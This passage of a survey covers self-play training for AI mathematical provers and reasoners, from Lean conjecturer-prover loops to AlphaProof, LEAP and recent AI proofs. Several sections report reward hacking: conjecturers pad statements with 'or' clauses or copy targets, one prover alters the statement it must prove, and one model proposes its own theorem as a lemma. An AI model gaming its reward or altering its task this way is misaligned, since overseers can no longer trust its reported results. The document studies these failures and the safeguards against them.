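where s is the share of the eight attempts that succeeded and G is the guide's score. The first factor becomes zero if no attempt succeeded, or if the solve rate is among the highest 30% in the batch. The guide scores a statement for relevance to its target (0 to 5), complexity of the conclusion (0 to 4) and redundancy of the assumptions (0 or 1), which gives

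G = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

A complexity of 3 or 4 makes G zero regardless of the rest.

Suppose the conjecturer writes a lemma with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundant assumptions, and the prover solves it in two of eight attempts. The reward for the lemma is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. If the conjecturer then joins the same lemma to several unrelated claims with "or", and the prover solves the result in only one of eight attempts, the new statement scores higher on difficulty alone, at 0.875 against 0.75. But the guide scores the complexity of its conclusion at 4, so its reward is zero.

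The guide's standards for judging conjectures came from people. After a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues read the conjectures, noted their faults and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise those faults. The guide did not learn during self-play. Bailey and colleagues think a fixed guide is probably not enough for the hardest problems, because what makes a good stepping stone will change as the prover improves.

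### The S-shaped curve and the gains over reinforcement learning

The main run lasted more than 200 rounds. Bailey and colleagues measured the cumulative solve rate, which is the share of targets solved at least once so far, and fitted this curve to it:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the number of attempts, R₀ is the solve rate at the start and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. M is the number of attempts at which the prover has covered half the distance from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 1, the prover would cover three quarters of the distance after 3M attempts and nine tenths after 9M. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of C.

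The fitted ceiling for Self-Guided Self-Play was 67.1%, 7% higher than for the best version of reinforcement learning alone, which trained the same prover on the same targets without conjectures. Self-Guided Self-Play passed that lower ceiling within 80 rounds. It also overtook STP, which Bailey and colleagues ran on the same targets, after about a million attempts.

After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family solves in four attempts at each. By then, the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target over 200 rounds, with training in between. This practice on a known list made up for the small model's size, but the result doesn't show that it would do better on problems that neither model has seen.

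The most suggestive result is that Self-Guided Self-Play, in 8 million attempts, solved nearly 10% (roughly 130) of the 1,346 targets that the baseline, reinforcement learning alone, never solved in 4 million. But the set contains only problems the baseline failed to solve, and the baseline had half as many attempts. Another baseline run might well have solved a few by luck. The fitted ceilings are a fairer comparison because they account for the different run lengths.

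The fits also have errors. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to random halves of the data from the main run, the ceiling varied by 1.1%, and when they removed the last 30% of the data, it fell by 1.6%. Neither check covers variation between runs.

### How the loop breaks down

Bailey and colleagues also removed or changed one part of the system at a time, so their experiments provide the best evidence so far on why mathematical self-play stalls.

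Without the guide, the fitted ceiling fell to 65.5% and the conjecturer's statements got worse. After about 4 million attempts, the conjecturer began producing long conclusions made of many clauses joined by "or". By the end, more than 80% of its statements had such conclusions, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion was nearly ten times the normal length. The prover had more solvable problems to train on than before but solved fewer targets. The 1.6-point drop is not much larger than the uncertainty in the fit, but the version with the guide was ahead throughout the run, and the change in the statements was too large to be chance.

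Removing the targets hurt the prover's results far more. With no targets and no guide, the conjecturer wrote theorems on any subject, and the prover did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. The right comparison is with the version that had targets but no guide, because the two differ mainly in whether the conjecturer sees the targets. Nearly all the benefit of self-play therefore depended on showing the conjecturer problems that people had chosen. Training on the unrestricted conjecturer's theorems may have improved the prover in other parts of mathematics, but a test on these targets wouldn't detect it.

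A conjecturer that never trains can't learn to pad its statements. Bailey and colleagues also tested this design, because DeepMind's AlphaProof uses a fixed conjecturer when it practises on variations of a hard problem. The fixed conjecturer did better than reinforcement learning alone but worse than either version with a trained conjecturer that saw the targets. The prover soon learned to prove the kinds of statement that the fixed conjecturer could write, so fewer and fewer of them were still worth training on.

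The prover can cause a breakdown as well. With a different training method, called CISPO, the prover's eight attempts at a problem quickly became nearly identical, so almost every statement had a solve rate of 0 or 1. Such statements earn the conjecturer no reward, which left it with nothing to learn from, and the system ended up no better than CISPO alone. A conjecturer can target the edge of the prover's ability only if the prover's attempts vary enough to show where that edge is.

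*CompassPlay* (2026) tests another way of choosing problems on the same 3,323 targets. Equally difficult problems can differ in how much they teach, so CompassPlay compares the change that training on a new statement would make to the prover with the change that training on a reference problem would make. The more closely the two changes point in the same direction, the higher the conjecturer's reward. In the Lean version, the reference was a target that the prover had already solved, and the conjecturer could see it. The conjecturer soon learned to get rewards by copying the target, and by round 75, 96% of the statements eligible for a reward were near copies, many with only the names changed.

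Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. CompassPlay then took 40% less computing time to solve as many targets as training with a difficulty-based reward had solved after 150 rounds. However, each method was run only once.

Provers find shortcuts too. *GAR* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained a prover against a model that merges pairs of human problems into harder ones. The prover sometimes altered the statement it was supposed to prove. Without a penalty for this, the share of proofs with such changes rose from 43% to 74% in five training steps.

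Minimo's padding, STP's drift into algebra, the "or" clauses and the copied targets are all cases of conjecturer collapse, in which the conjecturer keeps earning its reward while its statements lose their value. Each time, the proof checker correctly confirmed that the statements were provable, but the designers had to add a safeguard to make them worth proving. So far, they have added each safeguard after seeing what went wrong.

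### Why a fixed list can't show unbounded growth

The cumulative solve rate on a list of problems cannot exceed 100%, so it must eventually flatten even if the prover keeps improving at the same pace. Suppose the difficulty of the problems follows a bell curve, and every tenfold increase in computation raises the prover's ability by one standard deviation of that difficulty. The solve rate might then go from 2% to 16%, 50%, 84%, 98% and 99.9%. This curve is S-shaped, and it flattens at the end because few problems on the list are left to solve.

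The ceiling of 67.1% is far enough below 100% to look more like a real plateau, although some of the remaining targets may be unprovable. Bailey and colleagues removed the targets that GPT-5 mini called impossible but kept those it was unsure about. Most of the unproved LeanWorkbook statements that Dong and Ma checked by hand turned out to be unprovable. The fitted ceilings are therefore useful for comparing methods on the same list, but they can't establish where a prover's ability stops growing.

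A cumulative rate also can never fall. A prover that forgot everything it had learned would keep its score, and one that never trained would still gain a little from lucky attempts. Bailey and colleagues therefore also tracked how many targets the prover solved in each round, and that number rose steadily.

### A measure without a maximum

To detect sustained improvement, a test has to get harder as the prover gets stronger. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, show one way to do this. Their agent rewrites its own prompts, tools and procedure for finding proofs. When the best version does well enough, it replaces problems that every version in that generation solved with new ones, which are harder once it has mastered the current level. It then takes the new test, so that its two scores link the old scale to the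 new one:

new coefficient = old coefficient × (score on old test / score on new test)

If the best version scores 40% on the old test and 32% on the new one, the coefficient rises by a factor of 1.25, and later scores are weighted that much more. Over 15 generations, the coefficient rose from 1 to 3.17. On a separate set of 244 problems, the best agent from this run solved 45.1%, up from 12.7% at the start. The best agent from a run with a fixed test solved 32.0%.

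Some of the best version's score in each generation is usually due to luck, so that version will tend to do worse on a new test even if the new problems are no harder. This makes the coefficient linking the tests drift upwards. Running several older versions on each new test, instead of only the winner, would reduce the error. Li and colleagues also drew their problems from a finite pool written by people, so their scale can't be extended once the pool is used up.

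Elo ratings offer a better scale if problems are treated as opponents. The gap between a prover's rating and a problem's rating then predicts how often an attempt succeeds. Harder problems get higher ratings, and ratings have no maximum. Results from Wang and colleagues show how this could work. They tested their untrained prover on each new batch of merged problems alongside the version in training. The last column converts the difference between their results into Elo points.

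| Batch | Untrained prover's solve rate per attempt | Trained prover's solve rate per attempt | Trained prover's lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.16% | 29.16% | 0 |
| 2 | 16.50% | 23.71% | 79 |
| 3 | 11.58% | 20.53% | 118 |
| 4 | 7.61% | 20.08% | 194 |
| 5 | 7.69% | 21.79% | 210 |

The trained prover's widening lead shows that it was improving while the problems got harder, even though its own solve rate stayed around 20% after the first batch. The conversion is rough because it treats all problems in a batch as equally difficult, and five batches are too few to establish a trend.

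This lead also has the same defect as the Hanabi scores between copies. The prover and the model that writes its problems trained together, so some of the lead may come from familiarity with the kinds of problems that model writes. On miniF2F, training raised the share of problems solved within 32 attempts only from 77.87% to 80.33%. A rating of mathematical ability would need problems from outside the loop, such as theorems that mathematicians add to Mathlib after the tested version of the prover was saved. Older versions would take the same tests to keep the scale consistent.

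Such a rating would distinguish between two of the three senses of "unbounded". If it kept rising without levelling off, that would be evidence of sustained improvement, though no finite run could prove that the improvement would last. The rise would be evidence of acceleration only if each 100-point gain took less computation than the one before.

A high rating would still not show that the prover's own theorems are worth having. Ota and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5 suggests testing this by giving the new theorems to an unrelated prover and counting how many more human-written problems it can solve. Padded statements and renamed copies would not raise the count.

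## Self-play without a proof checker: what the exact verdict contributes

STP could learn from one correct proof in 19,000 attempts because Lean identified it. Most reasoning, and most AI research, has no such checker. Researchers have still used weaker ways of judging answers to run similar loops on computer programs, general knowledge and mathematics in ordinary prose. Since these problems are not theorems, they usually call the conjecturer the proposer and the prover the solver.

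### Running the code

Code comes closest to formal proof. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The system makes a problem by hiding one of the three. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits some examples. The computer then checks the answer by running code. In the first two cases, the verdict is exact if the program always gives the same output for the same input, so the system runs each program twice and discards it if the outputs differ. When the solver has to write the program, the computer can only test it on a few inputs.

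Zhao and colleagues supplied only a program that returns its input unchanged, and no problems. They trained coding language models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and self-play raised the models' average scores on code and mathematics tests by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the larger two kept improving.

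The 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had practised only on code. A general-purpose model of the same size rose from 27.5% to 38.4% through self-play, but the developer's own instruction-following version of that model scored 37.0%. Much of the apparent transfer from code to mathematics may therefore be ability that the model already had and that more conventional training also brings out.

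Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tested this idea in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 1% to 30%. The trained model is 30 times as likely to succeed with one attempt, but the original model already succeeds 99.4% of the time with 512 attempts. Chae and colleagues found this pattern in models trained with Absolute Zero. The trained models beat their starting models when given few attempts and did slightly worse when given many, though the latter difference was not statistically significant. Training had made good answers more frequent without measurably widening the range of problems the models could solve.

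Chae and colleagues also argue that self-play can't produce solutions that have zero probability under the starting model. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because a starting model may rule out very little. AlphaZero's random starting network gave some probability to every legal move, so the limit didn't stop it from becoming superhuman. The measurements at large k are better evidence of a limit than the formal argument.

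In other respects, self-play differed from ordinary reinforcement learning. It left about 46% of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights unchanged, compared with 94% to 98% in publicly available models trained on a fixed set of problems. The proposer's problems also got harder over time. But the models' answers became less varied, as they do in ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes the models less likely to find a new approach.

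### Answers from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extended the loop beyond code by using 20,000 documents. The proposer writes a question from a passage and takes the answer from the text. The solver, the same model in another role, has to answer without seeing the passage. At step 50, the proposer used a passage about the solar system to write a question with the Moon's diameter as its answer. By step 480, it used the same passage to write a question about how far away a star must be for an alien planet's moon to cover it exactly.

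SPICE raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, from 35.8% to 44.9% on mathematics and general reasoning tests, and the gains did not reverse during 640 training steps. To see whether both roles had improved, Liu and colleagues tested later versions of each against the other role's version saved at step 200. Later solvers raised the success rate on the saved proposer's questions from 55% to 85%. Later proposers reduced the saved solver's success rate from 55% to 35%, although faulty questions would also lower it, and a proposer can still misread its document or ask something ambiguous.

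The same loop reached 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them. The documents also supply new subject matter, so this difference doesn't isolate the value of a better verdict. When Liu and colleagues used only mathematical documents, the model did better at mathematics and worse at general reasoning than when they used only general documents.

### Majority vote and self-judgment

The loop in *R-Zero*, by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), has no outside source of answers. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base had gained 6.49 points on mathematics tests. But Liu and colleagues report in the SPICE paper that R-Zero's performance falls after three or four rounds, and that the accuracy of the answers it trains on drops from 79% to 63%.

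R-Zero's design makes wrong majority answers hard to avoid. It rewards the proposer most for questions on which half the solver's answers agree, because these are neither too easy nor too hard, but the most common answer to such questions is often wrong. Suppose the solver gives the right answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. Taking more votes makes that wrong answer more certain to win, and training then makes the solver give it more often. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a small model trained on competition problems that it nearly always got wrong. Its answers converged until almost all of them agreed, while its accuracy fell to zero.

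Lean's accuracy does not depend on how hard the problem is for the prover. A vote would have discarded STP's rare correct proofs, because each was found among thousands of failed attempts.

A model can also judge an answer by reading it. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tests this on logic puzzles. The model judges each answer several times, and training uses only the answers on which its judgments largely agree. These judgments were right more often than chance, and the model became better at both solving and judging after one round. One round is too few to show whether the gains last. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge together with the proposer and the solver.

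| Source of the verdict | Gain | When progress stopped | Accuracy of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution (Absolute Zero) | 5.7 to 13.2 points, code and mathematics | About step 200 for the smallest model; later for larger ones | Exact for predicting outputs of repeatable programs |
| Documents (SPICE) | 9.1 points, mathematics and general reasoning | No reversal in 640 steps | Depends on the proposer's reading |
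| Majority vote (R-Zero) | 6.49 points, mathematics | After 3 or 4 rounds | 79%, falling to 63% |
| The model's own judgment | Some improvement on logic puzzles | Tested for one round | Better than chance |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the gains come from different tests and starting models, and one round contains many training steps.

### Longer runs and apparent variety

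Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. Accuracy on unseen competition problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, so the model lost ability in the late rounds. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so changes in how the model wrote its answers could explain part of the decline.

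The performance of all six methods tested rose, levelled off and then declined over 15 rounds. Absolute Zero was one of the six, so a good verdict didn't prevent the decline.

Lack of variety is another likely cause. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies two ways in which a proposer's questions can look more varied than they are. R-Zero penalises similar questions within a batch, but the proposer can return to the same kinds of question in later rounds. R-Zero also measures similarity by wording, so it can treat questions about two painters, two taps and two trains as different even though all three may require only adding two rates.

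R-Diverse discourages both kinds of repetition. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average mathematics score from 42.6% to 52.6%, while R-Zero reached 48.9% and Absolute Zero 46.5%. R-Diverse, which had better questions, thus outperformed Absolute Zero, which had a more reliable verdict.

Choosing better questions can also delay the peak. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) records why the solver failed and uses that record to choose new questions. The solver's mathematics score peaked in round 5, versus round 3 in a version that explored freely. In the free version, label accuracy, measured against human-verified answers, fell from 83% to 65% in five rounds. Training with the record raised it to 72% on the same final questions.

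### The position paper on learnable information

Because a proposer and a solver are not opponents and have no equilibrium to approach, Wei Liu and colleagues ask in their position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML what could keep such a loop improving. In their slides, Liu and colleagues compare the process to a curriculum that the model arranges for itself. They argue that it stalls when the rounds stop supplying more structure that the model can learn, and they propose three conditions for avoiding this:

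- Setting and checking problems must stay easier than solving them, and improvements in the solver must carry over to the other roles. Otherwise the problems become too easy or the verdicts too poor.
- The model's capacity must grow, through more parameters or more computation per problem, because a fixed model can absorb only so much.
- The system must look for outside information suited to what it can't yet do, and turn it into new kinds of problem.

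Epiplexity measures the learnable structure in text. It can be estimated by comparing how well a model predicts each piece of text when the text first appears in training and again after training. If the probability the model gives to a word rises from 1/8 to 1/2, that word contributes log₂ 8 − log₂ 2 = 2 bits. Random digits contribute nothing unless the model memorises them.

Liu and colleagues used Absolute Zero's three kinds of task and found that stronger proposers produced more learnable structure. Writing a program from examples offered much more of this structure than the other two tasks. They also found that larger solvers extracted more of it up to a point and then less, which they attribute to memorisation.

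These measurements, together with the swings from round to round during self-play, support the diagnosis better than the remedy. Liu and colleagues did not show that a system meeting all three conditions keeps improving. AlphaZero kept the same network size and used no outside information, so the last two conditions can't be necessary for reaching superhuman strength. They could still be necessary for improving indefinitely, which AlphaZero couldn't do in a finite game. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that epiplexity is not yet a widely validated measure.

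Wang and colleagues provide a partial test. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. In all six methods, this difference fell below a tenth of its initial value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Adding outside problems after that point raised the mathematics average by another 2.1 points. The measure responds to anything unfamiliar, including noise, so a high value doesn't guarantee useful practice. But a value near zero was an early sign that a loop was running out of new material.

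### Checking the problems and checking the answers

In self-play, a checker can decide which problems are suitable for practice and mark the solver's answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two jobs in *Survive or Collapse*. A small model wrote Python programs and predicted what they would print. In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran without error and gave the same output when run twice. With or without the filter, Pu and colleagues marked answers either against the true output or by how many of 16 answers agreed. They repeated the experiment in a small invented language whose programs always give a single whole number.

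| Filter on problems | Marking of answers | Final accuracy, Python (start: 14%) | Final accuracy, invented language (start: 53%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | True output | 71% | 61% |
| Yes | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| No | True output | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| No | Agreement | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

With the filter in place, marking answers by agreement instead of by the true output lowered the score by only four points in Python and hardly at all in the invented language. Without the filter, the Python runs failed even when answers were marked by true output, because the proposer wrote programs whose output changed from one execution to the next, and those have no right answer to learn. The invented language can't express such programs, which is why marking by true output did little harm there even without a filter.

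This is the best evidence that exact marking matters less than people assume, but it doesn't show that a loop can do without exact checks, because the filter relied on running every program. In Lean, false statements need no filter of this kind because they never receive an accepted proof. Trying to prove them wastes computing time but doesn't train the prover on anything false. In prose mathematics, a question with a missing assumption can still get a confident majority answer.

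When Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the programs that failed the filter, agreement and correctness began to diverge in training, while accuracy on test problems hardly changed. Test accuracy was still 65% when they let through 20%, but 0.4% at 40%, so test scores alone would have given little warning of the drop.

Even with the strict filter and true outputs, the model did not keep improving. It learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly, and stopped at around step 440 because the proposer had run out of suitable new problems. A conjecturer in formal mathematics can run out in the same way.

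### The case for imperfect verdicts

An inexact verdict can still be useful for training, as long as right answers do better on average than wrong ones. If a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, right answers have an advantage of 50 percentage points. Pu and colleagues cite a proof by Rad and others that, on a fixed set of problems, learning becomes harmful only when this difference falls below zero. They also cite experiments by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye in which a verifier with up to 15% wrong labels gave most of the benefit of a perfect one.

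Learned judges of informal proofs are models that read a proof in ordinary language and look for errors. The strongest reason to take them seriously is that they can in principle be applied to the large part of mathematics that nobody has formalised. They have improved quickly, and they could also assess whether a theorem is interesting, which the Lean proof checker cannot do.

The kind of error matters as much as the rate. Random errors tend to cancel over many examples, but a judge that regularly overlooks one kind of gap will reward proofs that contain it, and the solver will learn to write more of them. In self-play, the proposer can make this worse by finding problems where the judge is easy to fool. The collapse in Pu and colleagues' experiment came much earlier than the theory for fixed problems predicts.

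Models can also write checkers instead of acting as judges. *Veritas* (2026) has a model write a program to check an AI agent's work on each task. On all four benchmarks, its checkers agreed with official verdicts more often than those of seven simpler systems did. On one benchmark, the generated checkers mostly erred by rejecting correct solutions, while the official ones more often accepted wrong solutions. Rejecting correct solutions is the safer error for a training loop because it only slows learning, whereas accepting wrong ones teaches the model mistakes. Nobody has yet tested these checkers in a training loop.

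Another approach is to practise on problems that a computer can check in order to solve one that it can't. In *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026), a model given a hard programming problem with no tests invents related problems, runs code to get the answers, and trains on them before returning to the original. On a set of hard problems, this raised the share of correct attempts by 35 percentage points. The training didn't help when the starting model almost never solved the original problem. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies a similar principle to tasks with many steps, discarding any task whose completion it can't verify.

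### How much the verdict explains

The SPICE paper includes the fairest comparison of methods, because Bo Liu and colleagues ran R-Zero and Absolute Zero on the same four starting models as their own system. The table gives the gain in average score, in percentage points.

| Starting model (score before training) | Majority vote (R-Zero) | Code execution (Absolute Zero) | Documents (SPICE) |
|---|---|---|---|
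| Qwen3-4B (35.8%) | 3.7 | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (43.0%) | 3.3 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B (14.7%) | 5.6 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| OctoThinker-8B (20.5%) | 9.4 | 8.9 | 11.9 |

Training with documents came first every time, and code execution and majority vote were never more than 1.4 points apart. If the reliability of the verdict decided the outcome, code execution would have come first and majority vote last. Absolute Zero, the code-execution method, is at a disadvantage because it practises only on code, while the tests cover mathematics and general reasoning. Over runs this short, what the model practised on seems to have mattered more than how reliably its answers were marked.

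The starting model affected the gain at least as much as the method did. The gain varied by 5.4 to 6.2 points between starting models trained with the same method, and by 2.4 to 5.4 points between methods applied to the same starting model. Stronger starting models didn't always gain more. OctoThinker-8B scored far lower than Qwen3-8B before training but gained much more, possibly because it had more existing ability for training to bring out.

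A system's starting strength also affects how accurate its verdicts need to be. Minimo could start from a random network because its checker could pick out the occasional valid proof. Voting among random answers would not have identified the correct ones. A capable model is right often enough for voting to work for a few rounds, so a comparison limited to capable models understates the value of an exact verdict. An exact verdict should help most on problems at the edge of a model's ability, where correct answers are rare.

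Researchers would have to change only the verdict to determine how much it contributes. They could run Self-Guided Self-Play on its 3,323 targets with a learned judge instead of Lean during training, and use Lean only for the final test. They could then repeat the experiment with starting models of different strengths.

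## Leading mathematical systems: how much of their success is self-play

Most of the experiments on mathematical self-play used small models and a few thousand problems. The strongest systems come from companies that have far more computing power and publish little about training. AlphaProof, which DeepMind modelled on AlphaZero, is the best-documented exception. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system in enough detail to separate what it learned by practice from what people supplied.

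### AlphaProof's search

Where AlphaZero chooses moves, AlphaProof chooses tactics, which are short Lean commands such as `omega` that carry out part of a proof. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the current state of the proof, suggests tactics and estimates T, the number of steps left. The search uses almost the same formula as AlphaZero's, but the value of a tactic is

Q = γ^(T − 1)

where γ is a constant below 1. If γ were 0.9, a goal one step from completion would score 1 and a goal 11 steps away would score 0.35, so the search favours short proofs.

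AlphaProof has no opponent, but the logic of a proof partly fills that role. A tactic often splits a goal into several subgoals, all of which must be proved. AlphaProof concentrates on the subgoal that looks hardest and values the whole split by it. To do so, it replaces Q with 1 − Q in its search formula, much as a chess program reverses the value of a position on the opponent's turn. The search therefore tests the weakest point of a plan, as a good opponent would, but only within a statement it already has.

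### Eighty million problems from human sources

Every game of chess starts from the same position, and self-play can reach every other position from there. Hubert and colleagues point out that mathematics has no such starting point, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of statements to practise on. They took about a million problems written in ordinary language and trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate them into Lean. They produced many translations of each problem, about 80 million statements in all. The translator's training began with some 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand.

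The translator was correct only 60% of the time on 50 representative Olympiad problems. Its errors did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and AlphaProof chose at random whether to try to prove or disprove each statement.

Before this practice, the network learned to predict 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, then to imitate 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. During practice, a scheduling program favoured new problems and problems that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not others. Hubert and colleagues call these problems "interesting", by which they mean much less than a mathematician would. The network trained on its own successful proofs and disproofs, but a tenth of the examples still came from Mathlib.

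AlphaProof found most of the solutions it learned from, but nearly all the problems came from people. Translating those problems also took more compute than practicing on them, about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips) compared with about 80,000.

### Practice on variants of one problem

When ordinary search fails, AlphaProof does something closer to self-play. A Gemini model writes variants of the hard problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas, drawing on a set of 791 examples. It then bases new variants on the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original problem.

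Even here, the practice starts from a problem someone else posed. Gemini also stays fixed while the prover learns, and in Bailey and colleagues' comparison a fixed conjecturer did worse than a trained one.

| Computation per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | Undergraduate (Putnam) problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 43.7% | 39.4% |
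| 50 TPU-days, with variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Each tenfold increase in computation added 4 or 5 percentage points on the Olympiad problems, which exclude geometry, and between 3 and 11 on the Putnam problems. As in Hex, each further gain of similar size required multiplying the computation. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the variants, because the runs that used them also had at least 100 times as much computation as the longest search.

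AlphaProof's best-known test was the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. It failed on the other two, both in combinatorics. Each success took two to three days of practice on variants, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six problems. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

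AlphaProof also had help from experts, who translated the problems into Lean by hand, and from a Gemini model, which proposed 500 candidate answers for each problem that required an answer as well as a proof. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem, but only 7% for the hardest.

### A general model inside a scaffold

By June 2026, a general language model could do comparable work in Lean without AlphaProof's specialised training. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro without fine-tuning it as a prover. When asked for complete Lean proofs of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, the model solved none of them in 128 attempts at each. It solved all 12 inside LEAP's scaffold, a program that organises the model's work.

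LEAP first has the model write an informal proof, translate it into Lean and revise the Lean version in response to error messages. If that fails, the model proposes lemmas from which the theorem would follow. Lean checks that the theorem follows from them, with `sorry` in place of the lemmas' proofs. The model then reviews whether the lemmas make the problem easier, and LEAP works on each in turn. It stores every lemma in a shared graph, so a lemma proved once can be used in several parts of the argument.

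Kung and colleagues tested this on 60 Olympiad-style problems, half of them harder than the rest.

| System | Easier half solved | Harder half solved |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialised Lean prover, 128 attempts | 10.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, 128 attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in another scaffold, Numina-Lean-Agent | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | 73.3% | 40.0% |
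| LEAP | 83.3% | 56.7% |

The last four rows use the same model, so the differences between them come from how the scaffold uses it. Error messages account for part of the gain. Gemini solved 36.6% of the easier half with one initial attempt and up to 20 revisions, compared with 20% from 128 separate attempts. The specialised prover did not benefit from revision and did slightly worse. The proof checker in LEAP therefore guides the search as well as confirming the result.

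LEAP also needed its reviewer. Without it, LEAP failed eight times on the hardest Putnam problem. In one of those runs, the model unfolded some definitions, folded them back up and proposed its original statement as a new lemma. Lean accepted the step because a statement follows from itself. As with the near copies in CompassPlay, the step was valid but made no progress. In LEAP, a language model's judgement was enough to prevent this failure.

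LEAP also proved all nine Erdős problems (questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős) that AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system with specialised proving components, had solved. None of this is self-play, because Gemini did not change during any run and all the problems came from people. But the results don't show that practice is unnecessary, because Gemini's original training may have included a lot of automatically marked mathematics.

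### Unit distances, 3-SAT and the Riemann hypothesis

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that a carefully spaced grid is essentially the best arrangement. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this with an infinite family of arrangements that beat the grid by a fixed power of n. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, people picked the problem and OpenAI's team gave it to the model.

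OpenAI says the model is a general-purpose reasoning system that, unlike AlphaProof, was not trained specifically for mathematics and, unlike LEAP, had no scaffold for searching through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler version. The argument needs an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems in which a certain measure of complexity stays bounded. Such sequences were already in the literature, and Alon and colleagues trace the crucial ideas, at least in retrospect, to three groups of earlier mathematicians. The model's contribution was to use these ideas from number theory to settle a question about points in the plane.

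3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, where each condition is an "or" of three yes-or-no facts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof, and Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Here too, computer scientists had posed this famous question long before.

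The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns certain zeros of a function, whose positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. These zeros all lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Before October 2026, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edges of the strip. That month, an OpenAI model proved that none lies to the right of 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the proof has a Lean certificate, which someone outside OpenAI replicated.

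On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with internal Claude models. Alpöge guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. It's less clear how much Lean guided the search for the proof, as well as confirming it. Anthropic has published little about how it trained the models behind either of its results.

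### What the record can show

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than between 1992 and 2025, and 16 times the pace of the best earlier year, which had four.

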